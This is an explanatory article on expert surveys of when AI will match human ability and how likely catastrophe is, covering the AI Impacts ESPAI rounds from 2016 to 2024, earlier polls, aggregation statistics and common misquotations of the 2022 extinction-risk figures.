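# Expert Surveys and Forecasts of Transformative AI: Timelines, Catastrophic Risk and the 2022 Survey

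## What is being forecast, and who has been asked?

In surveys of AI timelines, people who work on artificial intelligence estimate when machines will reach a stated level of ability, and often how well or badly this will turn out for humanity. Researchers have run such surveys since at least 1972. The longest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times since 2016. Its respondents have published papers at leading AI venues. The New York Times, The Economist and Vox all cited the 2022 round, and people still quote its results as a single year or percentage. To interpret such a figure, a reader needs to know which event the respondents had in mind and how many of them answered that question.

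In this literature, a *timeline* is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. Forecasters usually express it as the year by which they give a 50% chance of that AI arriving.

### Four names for the event

*Transformative AI* means AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition does not specify what the AI must be able to do. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that performs at or above human level across most intellectual work, whatever its effect on the economy. Each survey or forecasting platform sets its own test for AGI, so two "AGI dates" may well refer to different events. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that an AI might transform the economy without being general. For example, specialised systems might run most factories even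 if none of them could write a letter.

The main ESPAI question uses a third term, *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore work for which being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury, and to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. Someone who expects a world war in the 2030s must therefore set that expectation aside.

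A related question concerns *full automation of labour* (FAOL), the point at which, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. Respondents put FAOL many decades later than HLMI, even though the two seem nearly the same, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

Both definitions come with the instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption. Suppose that in 2030 a laboratory builds a system that does everything a payroll clerk does, with fewer errors and at lower cost. By the survey's definition, the occupation is fully automatable in 2030. Firms may still employ payroll clerks in 2040 because their records are in old software, their auditors want a person's signature, or they have not yet made the change. An HLMI date is therefore not a forecast of unemployment in that year, and companies' slowness to adopt new technology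 is not an objection to it. For narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, AI Impacts gives respondents a more concrete test, which counts a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to.

### Why collect opinions at all?

Forecasters can't estimate the probability of HLMI by counting past cases, as an insurer can with house fires, because HLMI has never happened and has no agreed class of similar events. They can extrapolate trends or build economic models, but they still have to judge which trend matters and what level of it would amount to HLMI.

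The case for asking AI researchers is that they know the technology and have watched it change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, credits surveys with the same advantage. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, which is a different skill from forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect the pace of AI.

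In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methodology, Grace gives two reasons for collecting guesses that are probably not reliable forecasts. The first is that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about an existential catastrophe, and a survey can show whether they are right. The second is that policy already rests on guesses. A government that decides whether to speed up or regulate a technology is betting on how it will turn out, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. The first reason seems more secure, because a poll is direct evidence of what researchers believe, while its value as a forecast depends on a track record that the pollsters have to establish separately.

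### Medians, means and "50% by 2045"

Take five invented researchers, who answer three questions each.

| Researcher | Year by which HLMI is 50% likely | Probability of HLMI by 2045 | Probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2032 | 80% | 5% |
| B | 2038 | 65% | 0% |
| C | 2045 | 50% | 1% |
| D | 2070 | 25% | 50% |
| E | 2200 | 5% | 10% |
| **Median** | **2045** | **50%** | **5%** |
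| **Mean** | **2077** | **45%** | **13%** |

Researcher C's "50% by 2045" means that C thinks HLMI is as likely to arrive by 2045 as to arrive later or never.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by five. If E had written 3000 instead of 2200, the mean year would jump from 2077 to 2237 and the median would stay at 2045. Forecast dates are nearly always skewed like this, because nobody can name a year in the past but anybody can name one in the far future. Probabilities of catastrophe are skewed in a similar way, and D's answer alone accounts for most of the 13% mean. The 5% median means only that at least half of the group answered 5% or more and at least half answered 5% or less, so it does not show a consensus.

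To get its headline dates, AI Impacts fits a smooth probability curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. This year is the *aggregate forecast*, which is neither the median nor the mean of the individual years. In the example, the average probability of HLMI by 2045 is 45%, so the aggregate date would fall somewhat after 2045, even though the median researcher answered 2045.

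### The polls before 2016

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, collected earlier polls before running their own. In one of these, from 1972, the early AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build computers with the intelligence of an adult human. A quarter said more than 50 years, and almost nobody said ten or less. Michie also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

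Later polls mostly took place at conferences, and the choice of conference seems to have affected the results a lot. At a 2006 meeting at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of the field, 123 participants voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and 41% chose "more than 50 years" while another 41% chose "never". Three years later, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel questioned 21 people at a conference devoted to AGI, who gave a 50% chance of machines doing Nobel-level research by 2045. Sandberg and Bostrom polled 35 attendees of another specialist conference in 2011 and got a median of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence. Both the questions and the audiences differed, and people who attend a conference on AGI presumably think that AGI is possible.

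Müller and Bostrom, two philosophers then at Oxford, tried to address this in 2012 and 2013 by surveying four groups. They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" to avoid terms already associated with a particular camp, and defined it as a machine that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of such a machine existing, choosing any year up to 5000 or ticking "never". They also assigned probabilities, totalling 100%, to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

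| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for 50% | Mean probability of a bad or extremely bad effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 35% |
| Two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 | 19% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 21% |
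| **All** | **170 of 549** | **31%** | **2040** | **31%** |

For years, people quoted this survey as showing that experts expect human-level AI around 2040 to 2050 and see about a one-in-three chance of a bad or extremely bad result. The date is fairly consistent across the groups, but it is a median. The mean was 2081, pulled up by the few who picked very distant years, and it excludes the 4% who ticked "never".

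The one-in-three figure is less reliable. Of the 170 replies, 115 came from the first two groups, whose members had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. Among the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors, who mostly do technical work in AI, the figure was about one in five. That is still high for a profession's estimate about its own goal, but the conference attendees raised the overall figure considerably.

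Müller and Bostrom also worried about *non-response bias*, which arises when people who decline to answer hold different opinions from those who accept. They had some reason to worry, since the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, wrote back, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents by personal email and got three more answers. These gave no sign that the majority who had not responded expected later dates, but three answers are too few to settle the question. They described their aim as gauging perceptions rather than producing well-founded predictions.

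### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Müller and Bostrom used the term HLMI for a machine that could do most professions at a typical human's level, whereas the ESPAI used it for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. A machine could meet the older definition and still fall far short of the newer one. The shift from Müller and Bostrom's date of 2040 to 2061 in the first ESPAI is therefore not evidence that researchers became more cautious.

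The larger change was in who was asked. AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading venues, rather than conference audiences. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the 2016 and 2022 rounds drew on two of the most prestigious, NeurIPS and ICML. For the 2022 round, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the team randomly divided everyone who had published at either conference the previous year between its own survey and another group's, then contacted everyone in its share whose address it could find. In 2023 the team added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents the fourth round, also gives the respondent counts for the first three. The invitation and reply figures for the fourth round come from the Hungarian news site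 Portfolio.

| Round | When fielded | Venues | Invitations | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | – | 352 | somewhat above the 2023 rate |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | about 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | December 2024 | the same six | 19,874 | 2,052 replies, 1,580 analysed | 10% |

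The number in the last row drops from 2,052 to 1,580 because the team removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts did not publish that round until September 2026, so the newest results in the series show what researchers thought 21 months earlier. The wider pool of venues is less of a problem for comparisons over time than it might seem, because the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held much the same opinions as the full sample.

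Zhang and colleagues also surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019, but they reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, and AI Impacts considers much of their data not directly comparable. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys a wider group every month. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), its members include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and *superforecasters*, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments.

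Questions in the ESPAI are assigned to respondents at random, which has caused a good deal of confusion. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts sends most questions to only 5% to 50% of respondents. In 2023 each person estimated dates for four tasks out of 39, which yielded around 250 estimates per task; 1,714 people estimated a date for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. AI Impacts also randomly assigns each respondent one of two framings for all the timing questions. Half get the *fixed-years framing* (how likely is this within 10, 20 or 50 years?) and half the *fixed-probabilities framing* (in how many years will this be 10%, 50% or 90% likely?).

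The questions about catastrophe combine both approaches. All respondents are asked about the long-run effect of HLMI and divide 100% among five categories, the worst of which is "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Each respondent then gets one of several direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2022, 149 of the 738 respondents answered the most general of these, and most of the others were never shown it. When AI Impacts checked response rates in 2023, an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and no ordinary question fell below 90%.

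Because each subset is drawn at random, it should not differ systematically from the respondents as a whole, but its smaller size makes its results noisier. If half of 149 people give an answer above some threshold, the sampling error on that share is about eight percentage points either way. For the 1,321 people who answered the same question in 2023, it is less than three.

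## When do AI researchers expect machines to outperform people at every task?

In the latest round of the ESPAI, from December 2024, the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042. In the first round, in 2016, the corresponding date was 2061. Grace and colleagues report the 2016 forecast, and Portfolio reports the 2024 forecast.

| Round | Year of 50% chance of HLMI | Years away at the time | Change in date since previous round |
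|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | – |
| 2022 | 2059, later revised to 2060 | 37 | 1 or 2 years earlier |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 12 or 13 years earlier |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 5 years earlier |

Between 2016 and 2022, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 37, which AI Impacts described in 2022 as the timeline becoming about eight years shorter. Six of those eight years were the time that had passed between the surveys. A forecaster who learns nothing new will keep roughly the same date, so the wait shrinks by a year every year. The date is therefore the better guide to whether researchers have changed their minds, and until 2022 it had hardly moved.

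Grace and colleagues also report that the 2022 aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029, and that the 2023 forecast moved this date to 2027. In October 2023, respondents therefore collectively gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within about four years and a 50% chance of taking more than 24 years.

The 2022 result appears as both 2059 and 2060 because AI Impacts revised its analysis, although no respondent had changed an answer. AI Impacts first published a wait of 36.6 years, which gives 2059, but the paper on the 2023 round describes 2047 as 13 years earlier than the previous result, which implies 2060. According to a footnote in the preprint by Grace and colleagues, small code changes and better data cleaning had moved the aggregate. Cleaning survey data involves some judgement, because AI Impacts discards answers that are logically impossible (such as a probability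 that falls as the number of years rises) and some others that suggest a misunderstanding. If choices like these can shift the date by a year, a one-year change between rounds means very little.

All four dates assume that science continues without major disruption, so anyone who thinks a large war or a collapse in chip production is possible should expect HLMI somewhat later. The 2022 round roughly indicates which disruptions would matter most, because AI Impacts also asked how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with fewer resources. The median answer was 60% less if the price of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of the actual 20. The median answers were 50% less with half the work on training data, 50% less with half the progress in algorithms, 35% less with half the funding, and 25% less with half the researchers' effort. Grace and colleagues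 suspect that some people misunderstood these questions, because more respondents than expected answered exactly 0% or 100% in 2023.

### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gives three numbers. Half the respondents give years and the other half give probabilities, so AI Impacts cannot average the answers directly. It first turns each person's three answers into a curve that gives a probability for every year.

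The curve comes from the gamma distribution, a standard family of distributions for waiting times. If t is the number of years from the survey, the probability that HLMI has arrived by then is

F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) × ∫ u^(k−1) e^(−u) du, integrated from 0 to t/θ

The gamma function Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The scale θ stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape k determines how the yearly chance of arrival changes over time. When k is 1, HLMI has the same chance of arriving each year if it has not arrived already. When k is larger than 1, that chance starts low and rises. Every gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and has a long right tail, which suits an event that cannot have happened already but may be far in the future.

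Each respondent has provided three pairs of a time t and a probability p. AI Impacts chooses the k and θ that make the following sum as small as possible:

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

It then averages the curves of all n respondents, giving each the same weight:

F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

Statisticians call this an equal mixture. The headline date is the mixture's median, the time T at which F̄(T) = 50%.

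The mixture F̄(t) is the chance that an arrival date falls within t years if we pick a respondent at random and then draw the date from that person's curve. The mixture is usually wider than a typical respondent's curve because it combines each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between people.

### A worked example

Suppose that three people respond, and that a gamma curve with shape 1 fits each of them perfectly. X gives HLMI a 50% chance within 5 years, Y within 40 years and Z within 60. With shape 1 the formula reduces to

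F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

where m is the person's own median. The three curves and their average then look like this:

| Years from now | X (m = 5) | Y (m = 40) | Z (m = 60) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 8% | 6% | 21% |
| 10 | 75% | 16% | 11% | 34% |
| 22 | 95% | 32% | 22% | **50%** |
| 40 | 99.6% | 50% | 37% | 62% |
| 60 | 100% | 65% | 50% | 72% |

The mixture reaches 50% after about 22 years, although the middle respondent's answer is 40 years and nobody's answer is within 15 years of 22. X gives a 95% chance that HLMI will arrive within those 22 years. X's forecast has a one-third weight, so it contributes about 32 percentage points, and Y and Z together need to contribute only 18.

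The headline figure can also change when the middle respondent's answer doesn't. If X says 20 years instead of 5, the mixture's median rises from 22 years to about 35, and Y is still in the middle with 40. If X keeps to 5 years and Z says 600 instead of 60, the median rises to about 36. One person can move the median only so far, because nobody's curve can go below zero or above 100%. For example, if X said 1 year instead of 5, the median would fall only from 22 years to 20.

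Summaries can easily make a date such as 2047 sound like the middle researcher's answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the 2023 result as "a median estimate of a 50 percent probability of HLMI by 2047", which most readers will take to mean that half of the researchers named an earlier year and half a later one. Somebody has checked the data to see whether that reading is badly wrong.

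### Other ways to fit and pool the answers

In December 2024, the AI Impacts post *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced a new analysis of the 2023 answers. For that analysis, published as *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) rewrote the code, made it public and tried alternatives at each step.

He began with the fitting. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so in general it cannot pass through three points. Most of the fits were acceptable, but he judged more than 15% of them extremely poor. One respondent had put the chance of an event within 150 years at 90%, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. Adamczewski blames the sum of squares, which treats an error of five percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%. He prefers the log loss, summed over the three points:

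−Σ [p log F(t) + (1 − p) log(1 − F(t))]

This penalises a curve heavily for being almost certain where the respondent was not. Adamczewski also tried replacing the gamma distribution with more flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. Neither change affected the aggregate much. He suggests that the many acceptable fits outweigh the bad ones, but admits he does not fully understand why the effect is so small.

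The choice of pooling method matters more. Averaging the years people give doesn't work when the answers are this skewed. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the year when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, and their median answer was 20 years away, while the mean was 1,310 years away.

Some statisticians recommend the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to very small and very large probabilities. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the lower answer drops to 0.1%, the ordinary average hardly changes, at 5.05%, but the geometric mean falls to 1.0%. The method would be reasonable if extreme answers reflected real knowledge, but it doesn't work on the ESPAI data. In almost any year, many of the individual curves are practically at 0% or 100%, and a single zero makes the whole result zero.

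Adamczewski chose the median of the probabilities in each year. In the worked example, this would reproduce Y's curve, giving 16% after 10 years, compared with 34% for the mean, and would not overtake the mean until about 120 years from now. In all six milestones he plotted, the median also gave lower probabilities than the mean in the early years and higher ones later, so it produced a more concentrated forecast.

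For HLMI alone, however, his methods give a 50% year very close to 2047. The 18-year gap in the worked example comes from an unusually lopsided group of three. In the 2023 data, the mean and the median happen to cross near 50%, so 2047 fairly describes the middle respondent's forecast, at least once AI Impacts has combined the two question formats. The mean and the median may not agree in other survey rounds or at other probabilities.

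Adamczewski's own headline date is nevertheless 2073, because he pools the HLMI answers with the much later FAOL answers and gives both equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 round | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues: HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Adamczewski: HLMI and FAOL together, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

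Adamczewski combines the two questions because they ask about almost the same event, yet people quote only one of them. Of the seven academic papers he found that cited either date, six cited only the HLMI date. The 26-year difference between 2047 and 2073 comes almost entirely from adding the FAOL answers, and very little of it from better statistics. Someone who thinks that FAOL respondents had a different event in mind, or that they misread the question, therefore has no reason to prefer 2073. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that combining the two is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean.

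He is much surer that nobody should summarise the survey with only the year by which the probability reaches 50%. He suggests saying that researchers consider full automation unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103.

### How far individuals disagree

Adamczewski tabulates the raw answers to the 2023 HLMI question, which reveal disagreement that the aggregate doesn't show. In the table, 15% of respondents answered at or below the low figure and 15% answered at or above the high figure.

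| Question | Low (15th percentile) | Median | High (85th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Probability within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Probability within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Probability within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

Respondents who named years gave earlier dates than those who named probabilities, but answers varied much more within each group than between the two. Some researchers consider HLMI almost certain within 40 years, while others put the chance at 10% or less. Grace and colleagues point out that disagreement this wide limits how many respondents can be close to the truth.

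Respondents seem to underestimate how much researchers disagree about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about this. Only 10% said "a lot", while 46% said "a moderate amount" and 44% "not much". Yet among those who estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of existing, the median was 20 years, and about 30% answered either 7 years or less or 50 years or more.

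A casual reader of the published charts could miss how much the respondents disagree. The narrow band around the aggregate curve is a 95% confidence interval, which measures how precisely the survey estimated the average opinion. It narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because more people answered, even though they agreed no more than before. According to Adamczewski, a band wide enough to contain 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

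### Why the date fell between 2022 and 2023

The forecast date moved 12 or 13 years earlier in fourteen months, after shifting by only a year or two in the previous six years. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the change. Grace and colleagues compared the two rounds' answers from respondents who had named years, using Yuen's test, which sets aside the most extreme answers before comparing averages. If opinion had not changed, a difference this large would appear in about one in ten thousand comparisons.

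The wider set of venues doesn't explain the fall in the date either. Authors from the old and new venues held similar opinions, so the date would presumably have fallen by about as much if AI Impacts had kept to NeurIPS and ICML. The wording is also an unlikely cause. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to the previous year's.

The remaining explanation is what happened during those fourteen months. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, Google and Anthropic released their own chatbots, many researchers signed two public letters about the dangers of AI, and several governments began to discuss regulation. Grace and colleagues list these developments but do not test which of them mattered. The timing makes it very likely that the new chatbots and the reaction to them played a large part in the change.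 Researchers may have learned something from the systems themselves, or they may have found it easier to state a near date once the subject was in the news. The publicity could also have changed which researchers replied.

The forecasts for 32 narrower tasks moved earlier by an average of only one year, compared with 13 years for HLMI, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Part of the reason is that respondents already expected most of these tasks within about a decade, which left little room for a 13-year fall. The share of respondents who said that progress in their own area had sped up during their time in it also rose only slightly, from 56% to 60%. Researchers seem to have changed their view of AI as a whole more than their view of the particular problems they work on. This could be a reaction to ChatGPT, a single system that could attempt many kinds of tasks, but the survey did not ask respondents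 why they chose their dates.

The new date is at least close to what researchers' impressions of their own areas imply. AI Impacts asked them how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they joined it. Someone who has worked in an area for five years and thinks it covered a fifth of the distance in that time would, at a constant pace, expect another 20 years. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, not far from the 24 years researchers gave when asked for a forecast directly.

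In the 2024 round, the date came forward by another five years over the next fourteen months, which suggests that the earlier fall was more than a brief shock. This time AI Impacts had invited authors from the same six venues, but the response rate was lower, so a change in who replied could still explain the shift. Asking the same people twice would rule this out. AI Impacts recontacted earlier respondents in 2022 for comparisons with 2016 and 2019, but the published fall from 2060 to 2047 is based on two separately recruited samples.

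### What respondents expected after HLMI

In 2022 AI Impacts also asked what would follow HLMI. One question was about the *intelligence explosion*, the idea that AI systems able to do research would improve AI itself, which would speed up research further. Respondents read a short version of the argument that, once AI systems do nearly all research and development, this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. They then rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct.

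| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% |
| About even (41–60%) | 22% | 21% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% |

The median answer in both years was "about even". A third of the 2022 respondents thought the argument more likely right than wrong, and nearly half thought it more likely wrong.

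The median respondent gave a 20% chance that machine intelligence would dramatically speed up global technological improvement (for example, by a factor of ten) within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would do so within 30 years. For machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", the medians were 10% within two years and 60% within 30. Between 339 and 386 people answered each of these questions.

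Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously. The answers are consistent, since the argument allows five years for the speed-up, and a person can believe it and still doubt that two years would be enough. More surprisingly, respondents considered a tenfold speed-up more likely than vastly superior machines, even though the question about such machines also counted those that were only "vastly cheaper" than people. Perhaps they thought that very many machines slightly better than human researchers would be enough to transform research.

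These probabilities are all for a set number of years after HLMI arrives. A respondent who expected HLMI in 2100 was forecasting for 2102 and 2130, so the 20% figure does not apply to any particular calendar year.

Respondents' answers to these questions have changed far less than their dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance? (2017)*, the paper on the first round, gives the same medians of 20% and 80% for faster technological progress, and neither had changed in 2023. Only the median for vastly better machines within 30 years changed, rising from 50% in 2016 to 60% in 2022, where it stayed. These medians can hide some changes because people tend to answer in round numbers. For instance, the share who called the intelligence-explosion argument "likely" rose from 17% to 26% between 2016 and 2022, while the median answer stayed at "about even".

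## What did the 2022 survey find about catastrophe?

The median respondent in 2022 gave a 5% chance that HLMI would turn out extremely badly for humanity, and the mean answer was 14%. AI Impacts also asked smaller random groups more directly about human extinction, and the medians were 5% and 10%. These became the survey's best-known results, but people often misquote them, partly because they come from three differently worded questions.

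### Three questions about risk

AI Impacts had already used the *five-outcome question* in 2016. In it, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity: extremely good (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

Extinction is only an example here, so one respondent might reserve the worst category for everyone dying, while another might include a lasting global dictatorship. Grace (2022) writes in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the wording seemed ambiguous in retrospect, so she added two questions that name the catastrophe. The *general question* asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human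 species. The *control question* asks for the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems will cause the same outcome. According to AI Impacts, the phrase about disempowerment covers futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive.

Neither of the direct questions is conditional on HLMI existing, and neither sets a deadline. Suppose someone thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of ever existing and, if it does, a 10% chance of leading to extinction. That person should put 10% on the worst of the five outcomes but only about 5% on the general question, unless they think weaker AI is dangerous too.

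### What respondents answered

AI Impacts received 559 answers to the five-outcome question in 2022.

| Long-run effect of HLMI | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 24% | 27% |
| On balance good | 20% | 26% | 30% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 17% | 14% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 14% | 9% |

The medians add up to 60% because a different person may be in the middle for each outcome. The means add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so they are better for comparing outcomes. On average, respondents gave a good effect a 50% chance and a bad effect a 31% chance. In 2016 the averages were 57% and 23%.

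Respondents disagreed widely about how likely the worst outcome was. A quarter gave it no chance, while 48% gave it at least 10%. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that 9% gave it at least 50%, up from 3% in 2016.

These shares explain how the same answers can have a median of 5% and a mean of 14%. Imagine 100 respondents in a line, ordered by their answer:

- 25 answered 0%.
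- 27 answered more than 0% but less than 10%.
- 39 answered at least 10% but less than 50%.
- 9 answered 50% or more.

The median answer, 5%, falls among the 27 people who answered more than 0% but less than 10%. Those 27 add less than 2.7 percentage points to the mean of 14%, and the 25 people who answered 0% add nothing. The 48 people who answered 10% or more therefore account for more than 11 points, and the nine highest answers alone account for at least 4.5. If all 48 had answered 100%, the mean would have been about 50% and the median would still have been 5%.

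People like round numbers, so a few answers can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. If about a dozen of the 559 respondents in 2022 had answered 10% instead of 5%, AI Impacts would have reported a median twice as high.

### Why the narrower question drew the higher answer

Among the 149 people who answered the general question, the median was 5% and the mean 15.7%. Among the 162 who answered the control question, the median was 10% and the mean 20.5%.

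These answers are inconsistent. The general question covers every case in which humans go extinct because they cannot control AI. It also covers cases in which AI causes extinction while fully under control, for example if a government used it to design a weapon. Extinction from loss of control therefore can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall.

AI Impacts offers two explanations. The first is chance, since different people answered the two questions. Nobody contradicted themselves, and the group asked about losing control of AI may have contained more worried people. The second is the *representativeness heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. Most people already know a story about machines that escape human control, while "future AI advances" may not bring anything particular to mind. An outcome can therefore seem more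 likely when the question includes a cause.

Chance was a reasonable explanation for the difference between the two groups in 2022. Grace pointed out that the median was near the divide between 5% and 10%, so a slightly different sample could have moved it from one to the other. The means don't rule out chance either. Given how much the answers varied, the means of two groups this size would differ by 4.8 percentage points or more about one time in twelve, even if the wording had no effect.

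The 2023 survey made it less likely that the gap was due to chance. Grace and colleagues received 1,321 answers to the general question and 661 to the control question, from separate groups, and the medians were again 5% and 10%. The gap between the means was smaller, at 3.2 points, but with so many more answers it would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The wording probably does have an effect, plausibly because the control question describes a more vivid scenario. Some people may instead have misread that question as asking how likely the outcome would be if humans could not control AI, which would lead to higher answers.

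The effect is smaller than it appears from the medians, however. In 2023, 47% of respondents asked the general question answered 10% or more, compared with 51% of those asked the control question. Because these shares fall just either side of half, a difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median.

### Did too few people answer?

AI Impacts says in its FAQ that it assigned the variants of the extinction questions at random. It was responding to a common complaint that only a handful of respondents answered these questions and that the others presumably skipped them. In 2023, 97% of respondents answered one of the two types of question that mention extinction, and 95% answered the other.

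The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, but some did not finish it. The much-quoted 10% for loss of control comes from the only 162 people who answered that question. The general question drew 149 answers.

The better defence of the 2022 figures is that the 2023 survey produced a similar result. The general question received about nine times as many answers in 2023, and the mean rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%.

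AI Impacts also argues that the variants support one another. In 2023 it added a third direct question, the general question with "within the next 100 years" at the end. Anyone who gives 5% to a catastrophe within 100 years must give at least 5% to one at any time, and anyone who gives 10% to a catastrophe through loss of control must give at least 10% to one from any AI-related cause. Since the median was at least 5% in every group, the median for the general question should be at least 5% across the whole sample. The argument is sound if people answer coherently, but the higher answers to the control question are a reason to doubt that they always do.

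### Common misquotations

Only 9% of respondents in 2022 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50% or higher. The claim that half of AI researchers expect AI to wipe out humanity is the crudest misquotation of the survey.

A more careful version of the claim is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction because we will fail to control AI. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin criticises the physicist Max Tegmark, the technology critic Tristan Harris and the historian Yuval Noah Harari for spreading a claim of this kind, and refers readers to a fact-check by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. The claim has a basis in the data, since the median answer to the control question was 10%, which means that at least half of those who answered it gave 10% or more. But only 162 of the 738 participants answered that question,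 and the participants were only 17% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted. The claim also mentions only extinction, while the question covered disempowerment as well. And it rests on the question with the highest answers. In the larger group that answered the five-outcome question, slightly less than half gave the worst outcome a chance of 10% or more.

Even so, the corrected claim is close to the original. At least half of a small random group of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment through loss of control at 10% or higher, as did at least half of a group four times as large a year later. Critics are right that speakers overstated how many people had said this, but the later data do not suggest that the small group was unusual.

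The 5% median is the probability of catastrophe that the middle respondent gave. Some people also misreport it as the share of researchers who expect a catastrophe. AI Impacts corrected this mistake in March 2023 and pointed out that nearly half of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

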